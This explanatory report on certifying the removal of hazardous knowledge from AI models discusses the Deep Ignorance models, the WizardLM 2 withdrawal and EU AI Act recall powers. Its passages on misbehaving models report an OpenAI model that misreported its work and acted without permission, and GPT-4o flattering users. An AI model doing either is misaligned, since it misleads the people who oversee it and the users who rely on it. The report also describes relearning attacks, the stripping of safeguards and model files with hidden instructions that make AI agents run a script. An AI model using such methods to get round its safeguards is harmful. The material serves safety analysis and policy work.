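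Testing a control model known to contain the knowledge would expose this kind of mistake. If that model passes, the certifier can't rely on any of the test's earlier passes and has to recheck those models with a test that works.

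## The Deep Ignorance models: which other models a failure implicates

If the test was sound, the investigator has to work out which other models share the fault. The Deep Ignorance models, a family of 18 language models, are a good practice case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute described them in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues built the models from a few shared training stages with different filters, and listed the stages used for each one. Nobody certified these research models, but an investigator can use the list to see which of them a given fault would affect.

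### Two training stages and three filters

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. Each was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of English web text. Most then went through a second stage, called annealing, with another 50 billion tokens. Half of that was web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions.

The keyword filter used 6,178 terms that another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flagged any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. It caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but roughly half of the documents it flagged there were harmless.

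The team handled flagged documents in three ways. The strict filter discarded them all. The two-stage filter sent them to the classifier and discarded those scoring above 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. A lenient version of the two-stage filter raised that threshold to 0.5 and removed 2%.

Some models also went through circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern. Some of these also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs the internal activity to bring out the hazardous knowledge while training the model to resist those disturbances. Two other models were trained on biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to include false facts.

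The table shows the 14 finished models. The other four are copies saved after pretraining, one for each filter and one with no filter.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3: plain, with circuit breaking, with both safeguards |
| Strict | Strict | 5: the same three versions, plus two trained on false papers |
| Strict | Two-stage | 3: plain, with circuit breaking, with both safeguards |
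| Two-stage | Strict | 1 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 1 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 1 |

### What filtering did and didn't prevent

On the 868 harder-to-guess biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with strict filtering throughout scored 35.4%. When the models couldn't see the answer options, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed the average score on general tests. But the unfiltered model wasn't an expert in biology either, because the team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how filtering would work in a much more capable model.

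The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues ran four relearning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. Two attacks changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

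Filtered models could still use hazardous information in a prompt, but circuit breaking prevented this in a test of 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. No combination of safeguards worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. A certificate should therefore specify whether it covers information in the prompt. If it doesn't, a tester who pastes in a paper and gets a good answer hasn't found a failure.

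The retraining is also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good documents to be an attacker's main obstacle, though they say nobody yet understands how much document quality matters.

### Tracing a failure back to its stage

Suppose a certifier finds hazardous knowledge in the plain model with strict filtering at both stages. The cause might be a paper that describes dangerous work in unusual vocabulary and contains only one of the 6,178 keywords. Every filter in the family starts with those keywords, so the paper would be in the training data of all 11 finished filtered models. If it was in the annealing data, the copies saved after pretraining would lack the knowledge, and testing one of them would show that the model learned it during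 annealing.

Some leakage of this kind is almost certain, because a keyword filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents will miss about 200 in every 10,000. A few missed documents may not teach a model much, since these filtered models presumably trained on some too and still scored no better than chance on the harder version of the test. The investigator would need to show that the missed documents contain the answers the model gave.

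A mistake by the classifier would spread less widely. If it wrongly cleared a flagged paper in the annealing data, the paper would reach only the five finished models that used the classifier at that stage. If the paper instead scored 0.2, the two-stage filter would remove it, and only the model with the lenient filter would train on it. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a record of each document's keyword matches, its classifier score, the threshold applied and the datasets it ended up in.

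If a later training set was never filtered, every model trained on it is suspect, including models from other pipelines. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models on false papers at a late stage, hoping the false facts would make hazardous knowledge harder to learn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the papers made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions, in which case the higher scores would be partly a fault in the test. Either way, a list of the datasets used at each stage would show that the other 12 finished models never trained on those papers and so don't have this fault.

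The same team handled another late addition more carefully. They ran the keyword filter over about 99,000 exam questions before training a filtered and an unfiltered model on them. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous biology test, so the gain probably came from practice with the question format. A certifier can make the same comparison by putting an unfiltered model through the suspect stage.

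Knowledge that a model has pieced together from permitted text is harder to trace, because there may be no single document to find. The protein study gives some evidence that this can happen. A filtered model that had trained on no viral proteins got better at predicting how mutations affect them after further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. It closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of measurements and 33% on another. Proteins of all kinds obey the same chemistry, which may have helped the model generalise, so language models may not generalise to the same extent.

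In this case, every sibling model trained on the permitted text is suspect, even if its filter worked as the developer intended. The document records would help only by showing that no hazardous source got through the filter. To test the explanation, the developer could train small models with and without the suspected text and compare them. If the results confirmed it, the developer would have to filter more broadly or ask for a certificate with a weaker guarantee.

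The last possibility is a fault in a single training run, such as a script that loaded the unfiltered data by mistake. If this happened during annealing, it would affect the plain model and the two safeguarded versions built from it. If it happened during strictly filtered pretraining, it would affect all eight finished models with that pretraining filter, assuming they started from the same saved copy. If the run's log recorded a hash of every data file the software read, an investigator could compare those hashes with the hashes of the filtered files. Without such a log, the developer might have to repeat the run, which took about five days on 128 specialised chips for these small models and would take far longer for a large commercial one.

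An added safeguard can also hide a fault in an earlier stage. On question tests, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking did about as well as the filtered models. A filtered sibling with circuit breaking could therefore pass these tests even if its filter had removed nothing. Investigators should test the version saved before the safeguard was added, or use a relearning test.

### Why unlearned models tend to fail together

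When a developer relies on unlearning, its models usually share an unlearning method as well as data. Researchers have repeatedly found that one kind of relearning test defeats many unlearning methods.

The clearest early demonstration came from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They defined removal by the condition

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer to a question. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, the weights after unlearning give no clue to which answer was correct.

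Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they approximated it with facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and asked about the rest. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the remaining facts, so any answers it recovered had been hidden rather than removed. Under all three unlearning methods they tried, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had left its other abilities nearly intact. Facts that a model had learned only in a late round of training seemed easier to remove, so tests with invented facts, which are taught late, may make unlearning look better than it is.

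*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) got a similar result without using any of the removed facts. Retraining unlearned models on general web pages returned their biology scores to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* then compared eight methods on one base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers saved eight versions of the model under each method and added a published TAR model, for 65 in all. They ran 11 attacks on these models, five using only prompts and six altering the weights or internal activity. The table shows the best version from each method, with scores on the WMDP biology questions as percentages. The last column is the model's conversation quality, scored out of 10.

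| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
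| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Sixteen steps of further training were enough to undo leading methods. TAR held out best, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

The pattern continued this year. In September, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reported relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Five methods had changed the model substantially without badly damaging it, and for all five, relearning raised accuracy on the unlearned material by between 6 and 30 percentage points. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on cybersecurity text also brought back unlearned biology, and vice versa. This suggests that the method had put one removable block in front of both subjects rather than erasing each separately.

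Models at different stages of unlearning and from several research groups failed the same kind of test, which is strong evidence against the methods. If the cause were an engineer setting up one model's unlearning badly, other models made the same way should have passed. A certifier that sees an unlearned model fail a relearning test should suspect every model that relies on the same method, even one from another developer with entirely separate data. The certifier can't clear those models from good records, because the engineers may have followed the method perfectly, so each model needs its own relearning test.

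The other models won't necessarily fail to the same degree. TRIAGE found that RMU clearly affected the Llama models but barely changed the internal workings of Qwen3-32B, a larger model. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, the most successful prompt attack on a method called OrthoGrad brought the biology score to 62% on Llama-3-8B and 47% on Zephyr-7B. Results also depend on the test settings, as the TAR dispute showed.

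### Newer methods that claim better resistance

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for these shared failures. A model's internal activity varies a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mostly change the few dominant directions, which further training easily restores. By their approximation, the share of the change that an attacker reverses in direction k is

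1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack would reverse only about 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore focuses on the directions with little variance. On biology questions, the original model scored 64.0%. After RMU it scored 26.7%, and relearning raised that to 49.8%. Adding MCU to RMU barely lowered the score after relearning, to 48.7%. The best combination added MCU to two other recent techniques and scored 22.8% before relearning and 26.4% after. Without MCU, those two techniques scored 29.7% after relearning, so they account for most of the biology result. MCU made more difference in cybersecurity, where it cut the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

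This improves on the methods in the table, and Xiao and colleagues also found a benefit on two other model families. But they ran the attacks on their own method, as TAR's inventors did at first. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With one poor choice of how many dominant directions to leave alone, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%. A developer could apply a good method badly to one model, and the certifier would need a record of the settings to tell that apart from a flaw in the method.

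Other new methods have done less well. *BLADE* (2026) scored best of eight methods in one test of ordinary questions about invented people, but both it and another method, PDU, did worse when the researchers retrained the models on the facts the methods were meant to remove.

*DETER*, from November, combines filtering and unlearning. It filters the data, then interrupts pretraining every 50 steps to push the model away from a sample of the discarded documents. With medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, a model of about one billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's prediction error, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is still very little text and far below the 305 million in the Deep Ignorance attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though.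 Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model may be much easier than answering expert questions.

### Passes and failures at different model sizes

Developers often release one model in several sizes, and a certifier would like to test one size and apply the result to the others. Nobody has tracked failures across a series of certified commercial models, so no one knows how often a failure in one predicts a failure in another. The closest evidence comes from research models that share a design and a filter but differ in size.

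The protein study, published in October 2026, is the most useful. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as other language models learn to predict words. The researchers trained one design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, giving each the same amount of training. They removed viral proteins from some models' training data and left them in for others, then retrained filtered models on the missing viral proteins.

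The filter had a larger effect in larger models. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, it made a statistically clear difference only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A certifier that tested only the smallest model might have concluded that the filter was useless. But the filtered models also improved at this task with size, about a third as much as the unfiltered ones. With a fixed pass mark, a small model could therefore pass while a larger one with the same filter failed.

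A relearning test could give the opposite result. The researchers measured how much computing it took for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one of the same size at predicting viral sequences. The two smallest models needed less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). The model with 650 million parameters needed between 4.1 and 4.6, and the largest needed between 14 and 24. If the certificate required a model to withstand 5 exaFLOPs of retraining by an attacker, only the largest model would pass. Yet the largest model is probably the most dangerous once retrained, and retraining it cost less than $80.

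The averages also hid large differences between viruses. In the largest model, one virus family accounted for about 77% of the filter's measured effect on sequence prediction. In the mutation test, two other families showed almost no effect. These differences are another reason to report scores by subject.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why the largest model needed at least 350 times as much retraining as the smallest. It is less clear that the trend applies to language models. The larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, but in DETER's experiments with filtering alone, the number of tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at about a billion.

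A certifier therefore can't assume that the largest model is either the hardest or the easiest case. It should give at least the smallest and largest models both direct questions and a relearning test. If their results differ, it should test the sizes in between before deciding which models the certificate still covers.

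## WizardLM 2: withdrawing weights already published

When a certifier revokes a model's certificate, the developer has to get the model out of use. It can switch off a model running on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it has no access to the copies that other people hold. Microsoft faced this problem in April 2024, when it tried to withdraw its WizardLM 2 model.

### The release and the removal

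A Microsoft research group in Beijing announced WizardLM 2, a family of language models, on Monday 15 April 2024. The largest had 141 billion parameters. The group had made it by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and rated it only slightly below one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft deleted it a few hours later.

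The group explained the next day that it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the group promised to finish the test quickly and re-release the models as soon as possible. Microsoft requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tests whether a model can do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content.

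By then, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to the code and model sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Customised versions followed. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media and doesn't appear to have released the models again. By May 2025, the group seemed to have left for the Chinese company Tencent. The copies are still in use. In July 2026, the page for one of them, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many companies' models, still listed the model under Microsoft's name that year on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

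The missing test was for toxicity, which covers insults, threats, sexual content and similar output, rather than hazardous knowledge. The model had not failed it, since Microsoft withdrew the model before anyone at the company had run the test. OctoAI, which kept offering the model to its customers, had an outside firm test it that week. In OctoAI's *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b*, the model passed 98.33% of the time on average across nine kinds of prompt, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was built on. It failed two of 50 adversarial prompts, all of which Mixtral passed. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but nothing in the figures suggests that the model was dangerous.

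The case is therefore evidence about how withdrawal works, not about removal pipelines. It may also make withdrawal look less effective than it is, because hosts had little reason to delete a model that seemed harmless, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have pressed them to.

The incident also exposes a weakness in release procedures. Microsoft required approval, but the researchers were able to upload the files without it. A certifier could require that someone outside the research team control the account that publishes the weights.

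### What a developer can still do

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies of a model. A developer can still reduce how many new copies people make and how many honest users keep running the old ones.

The developer can first delete its own files. This stops only people who would have downloaded the model from the official page, not those who already have a copy or find one elsewhere. It can also hurt people who use other models. Microsoft's deletion took down older WizardLM models too, which together had more than 100,000 downloads a month. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said this had broken a number of open-source projects and that he was still trying to reach Microsoft. A developer should delete only the models in question and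 leave their pages up with a notice. If the official page disappears, people searching for the model will find only the re-uploads, which carry no warning.

The developer can also ask hosts to remove other people's copies and derivatives (models made by altering the original). This affects everyone who relies on those hosts. For a very large model, the most useful hosts to ask may be the services that run it for customers, because an ordinary home computer can't run it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest WizardLM 2 model take up about 282 gigabytes. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, takes up about 14 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes a lot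 of computing power and skill. Those groups can keep private copies that no host can delete.

Ending a model's licence has limited effect. The WizardLM 2 copy on Hugging Face carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows redistribution. Its copyright permission is irrevocable, so Microsoft could not cancel it, and the people who uploaded copies were probably within their rights. A developer could instead write a licence that ends if the model loses its certificate. Businesses and large hosts would mostly comply, and the developer could demand removal, not just request it. But someone planning a biological attack would ignore the licence. Even honest users might never see the clause, because use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives, as Tse and colleagues note. Ending technical support is similarly limited, because it affects only users who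 wanted support.

A warning reaches people who follow the developer's announcements or have left contact details. Some hosts let a developer require users to accept conditions before downloading, which can also give the developer a list of people to contact. But the list wouldn't include anyone who got the model from a friend or a re-upload, or who runs a derivative without knowing what it came from. Drug companies can at least check whether their wholesalers and pharmacies acted on a recall notice, while the developer of an open-weight model often can't identify who has it.

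Finally, the developer can publish a corrected version. As Tse and colleagues point out, a company that hosts its own model can give everyone a fix at once, while a fix to an open model works only if other developers adopt it. A hospital would probably switch, especially if the new version was also better at ordinary medicine. People who have customised the old version would have to repeat their work, so some would delay switching. Anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge will keep the old version.

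The correction also has to remove the knowledge rather than teach the model to refuse questions about it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Within six weeks of WizardLM 2's withdrawal, someone had edited its smallest model to weaken its refusals (Featherless AI, *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*, 2024).

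### How much removal by hosts achieves

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get copies that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how much misuse removal prevents. The available evidence concerns only whether hosts remove models at all.

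Hugging Face has a patchy record of removing models whose safeguards have been stripped out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped in this way. In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, and other users were offering models that they described as built for cyberattacks.

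Hugging Face bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one of these models and not the others. It is hard to decide which models such a ban covers. The developer of a popular tool for stripping safeguards argues that the tool only makes a model answer every question, which doesn't make the model a criminal's tool. A withdrawn certificate would give hosts firmer grounds for acting, because they would have a named file and a documented test result and wouldn't have to guess what the uploader intended.

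One host's decision to remove a model doesn't bind other hosts, even when the grounds for removal are firm. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five collections of malicious model files that a security firm found on the site. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five, but one of the files was still available from another host, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

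Cornelißen recognised that file because its cryptographic hash matched the one in the security firm's report. A certifier could likewise give every major host the hash of each withdrawn file, so that hosts could automatically find exact copies, even under other names. OctoAI, for example, offered WizardLM 2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

Hashes won't identify derivatives. Researchers have methods for tracing a derivative to its original model, but Tse and colleagues say people can defeat these methods with some effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thoroughly mapping open-weight models and their descendants would take large-scale projects. A host that suspects an upload is a derivative could run the certifier's test that the original model failed, though doing this for thousands of uploads would be expensive.

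It is debatable how much withdrawing the weights would reduce the risk of a biological attack. Organised groups with laboratories are the most capable of using the knowledge, and they would find a copy. But the model is worrying partly because it could help people with little training, and some of them would give up if it were hard to find. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point about hacking models. He says determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but that is different from offering the result to everyone. Removal takes little effort, so a certifier should ask for it every time, but shouldn't treat the model as contained afterwards.

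### Rolling back a closed model, or never releasing it

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If testers had found a serious fault in that model, OpenAI could not have replaced the copies on other people's computers.

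A rollback has limits too, because it can't take back answers that users have already received and it requires an earlier version without the fault. If a flawed data filter caused a certified model to fail, the previous version may well have been trained on data that went through the same filter. In that case, the developer should take the service offline or go back to a version that has passed the check that exposed the fault.

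It is safer to find the fault before release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, but AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) said OpenAI would not release the model.

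These were faults in the model's behaviour, so the case is not evidence about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI gave up a product launch, but because it acted before the release, it had no public copies to track down and no customers to move to another model.

An open-weight developer has the same power until it uploads the weights. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives testers more time to find a fault while the developer can still act on it. It gives no protection once the weights are public, as the stripped versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face show.

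A certifier should therefore finish its relearning tests before the developer releases an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues also argue that open models need a wider safety margin, because the developer can't add controls later. After an inconclusive result, for instance, a developer might keep a hosted model available to a few trusted customers, but it should not publish the weights of an open one.

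### Announcing the failure

Withdrawing a model can make people want it. OctoAI described "a surge in interest" after Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, with Reddit users asking for a model they presumed to be toxic and many people uploading copies. This is one company's impression, with no download figures, and some of those people probably just wanted a good free model. The official explanation was only that the group had missed a test. Announcing that a model had failed a test for weapons knowledge would interest more dangerous people.

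The case for delaying publication is strongest for the details of the failed check. An attacker could learn from the subject of the failed questions what the model can help with, and the testing method may be even more useful. As the dispute over TAR showed, small changes in training settings can decide whether removed knowledge comes back, so publishing the settings that worked would save an attacker a lot of trial and error.

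Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and they often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready and then publish the details. This works because attackers want to break into other people's computers, and the flaw becomes less useful as those people install the fix. Someone misusing a language model runs their own copy and will never install the fix. The method stays useful to them for as long as copies exist, so waiting for a corrected version doesn't make the method safe to publish.

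The main reason to disclose a failed check is that other people need to act on it. A company that has built a product on the failed model can't replace it without knowing about the failure. Other developers who used the same data filter or unlearning method need enough detail to check their own models. Outside researchers can't challenge a mistaken finding if they never see it. Certifiers also have a selfish reason to stay silent, because a failed check makes their earlier approval look bad.

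A withdrawal is unlikely to stay secret. People noticed the deletion of WizardLM 2 within hours, and any certifier that publishes a list of certified models will reveal a withdrawal as soon as it updates the list.

A reasonable compromise is to release the information in stages. The certifier would first send the file hashes to the main hosts in confidence and agree with them on an hour to stop all downloads, so that people had less time to copy the model from a site that still offered it after others had removed it. The certifier and developer would then publish a short notice the same day, naming the model and asking users to stop using it and delete their copies, but leaving out the subject and the method. If the certifier used the same wording for every withdrawal, including those for missing paperwork, the notice wouldn't reveal that anyone had found hazardous knowledge. But people would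 then suspect hazardous knowledge even when a developer had only filed its records late.

Developers whose models might have the same fault, and a few independent researchers who could check the finding, would get the technical details in confidence. The certifier should commit in advance to a date for a fuller public account, perhaps 90 days later, so that it can't postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely. That account could explain which stage of the pipeline failed and what the developer changed, without giving the prompts or training settings.

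If the hosts have stopped downloads, the public notice can wait a day or two with little harm. If a major host refuses, each day without a notice adds new copies, and many of the people downloading them would have stayed away if they had known about the problem. A model with 3 million downloads a month is downloaded about 100,000 times a day, although many of these are repeat downloads by the same users.

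If a model exists only on the developer's servers, the developer can take it offline before explaining openly what went wrong. Even then, it should be careful about describing the attack. If the model failed because of a common unlearning technique, the same attack may work on other companies' open-weight models.

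## The EU AI Act: who can suspend a certificate or order a withdrawal

A certifier can take back its own certificate, but forcing a developer or website to take a model down requires public authority, which a certifier usually lacks. Under the European Union's AI Act, approved certifiers can suspend certificates for certain AI systems, and the European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market. But the Act provides no certificates for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models, so a certifier of removal pipelines would have to adopt rules from elsewhere.

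### What recall and withdrawal mean

Article 3 of the Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to retrieve an AI system already supplied to deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. Deployers are the people and organisations that use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market.

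The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is one component of it. Yet Article 93 allows the Commission to have a "model" withdrawn or recalled. The natural reading is that both words mean the same for models as for systems, but a developer could dispute this to resist a recall.

The words "aims to" matter for open-weight models because a developer could probably comply with a recall by deleting its files, writing to known users and asking hosts to remove other copies, even if thousands of copies stayed in use. The definition of a deployer leaves another gap, because it excludes someone who experiments with a downloaded model at home for private reasons.

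### The Commission's power over models

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the Commission may request from a provider, the company that puts a model on the market. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk, or steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

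The Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of systemic risks, which come from the most capable models and can spread widely, for example by harming public health or security. The paragraph on withdrawal and recall sets only the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate", although they are harsher measures. A recital reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce a provider's obligations. No article of the Act requires a developer to remove hazardous knowledge, so a failed check wouldn't prove a breach. The Commission would have to build a case about systemic risk, using the failed check as evidence.

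The European Commission would probably start by asking for the developer's records. Under *Article 91*, it can demand documentation and other information needed to judge compliance, and it must mention the fines for misleading answers in its request. It could then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

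The same recital gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. An open-weight model with 100,000 downloads a day would be downloaded about 1.4 million times in those two weeks. The law allows a shorter period in urgent cases, and a failed check on a downloadable model would probably qualify.

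artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these rules, including through recalls. In December 2026 the power is only four months old, too new to have much of a track record.

The Act also covers open-weight models. Its definition of making a model available, which Springlex also reproduces, includes commercial supply even when the model is free, so it covers a company that uploads weights for anyone to download, but might not cover a hobbyist who does the same. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act's reach is limited in practice because Article 93 is aimed at the provider, not at the many people who may have uploaded copies, and the definition concerns only the Union's market.

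### Suspending, narrowing or withdrawing a certificate

The Act's certificates are for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices. Notified bodies, which are certifiers approved by a national authority, examine some of these systems and certify those that meet the requirements. The certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, unless the notified body renews them.

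Under Article 44, a notified body that finds a certified system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the system by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. Under Article 45, the body must also tell the national authority and, for suspensions and withdrawals, other notified bodies. Telling other certifiers would be useful for removal certificates, because a developer that lost one could otherwise take the same pipeline to a more lenient certifier.

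A notified body can also lose its own approval. Under Article 36, the national authority must then assess the effect on the certificates that body issued and require it to suspend or withdraw any it shouldn't have issued. A certifier might deserve the same treatment if no model could have failed its test, as with the early screen that Yang and Yeung tried.

A private certifier outside the Act could follow ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. It suits removal certificates fairly well because they cover both a process and its products. When the certifier has substantiated a failure to meet the requirements, it must decide what to do. The standard gives four examples:

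- keep the certificate in force on conditions, such as more frequent testing
- reduce its scope to exclude the products that fail
- suspend it until the client has fixed the problem
- withdraw it.

If the mistake affected only one model, the certifier would do well to reduce the certificate's scope, since the siblings could stay on it. If the pipeline itself might be at fault, a narrower certificate would still cover models that nobody has cleared, so the certifier would do better to suspend the whole certificate. The standard then requires the certifier to tell the developer what would end the suspension. A developer whose filter had missed papers in Russian might have to screen the data again and pass new relearning tests on every sibling.

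Article 44's deadline for repairs needs adapting for open-weight models. It makes sense for a system the provider can update, because customers will get the repaired version. But if an open-weight model is due for publication next week, a month's grace would let the developer release it under a certificate that the certifier already doubts. The certifier should therefore suspend the certificate before setting a deadline.

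### What a suspension would stop

A certificate is the certifier's own statement, so the certifier can retract it by changing an entry in a public register, without finding copies of the model or getting the developer's cooperation. Suspending a certificate also requires less evidence than a regulator would need for a recall. The certifier only has to conclude that it can no longer vouch for the model, which may be true within hours of a failed check, while showing that the model is dangerous could take months.

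A suspension is also easy to reverse, while publishing weights is not. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a probability p that the pipeline is flawed. Suspending the certificate delays the next release at a cost D if the pipeline turns out to be sound. Not suspending it leads to an irretrievable release with a cost H if the pipeline is flawed. Suspension is then the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

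If H is 20 times D, the certifier should suspend the certificate whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Nobody can measure H for a model with weapons knowledge, but it could easily be far more than 20 times the loss from a few weeks' delay.

Suspending a whole pipeline's certificate would stop the certifier from approving new models made with that pipeline. The developer would have to stop advertising the pipeline and its models as certified, including models that had passed. Customers whose contracts require a certified model could refuse to buy, and a host could decline to publish the weights. The suspension would not affect copies already in circulation.

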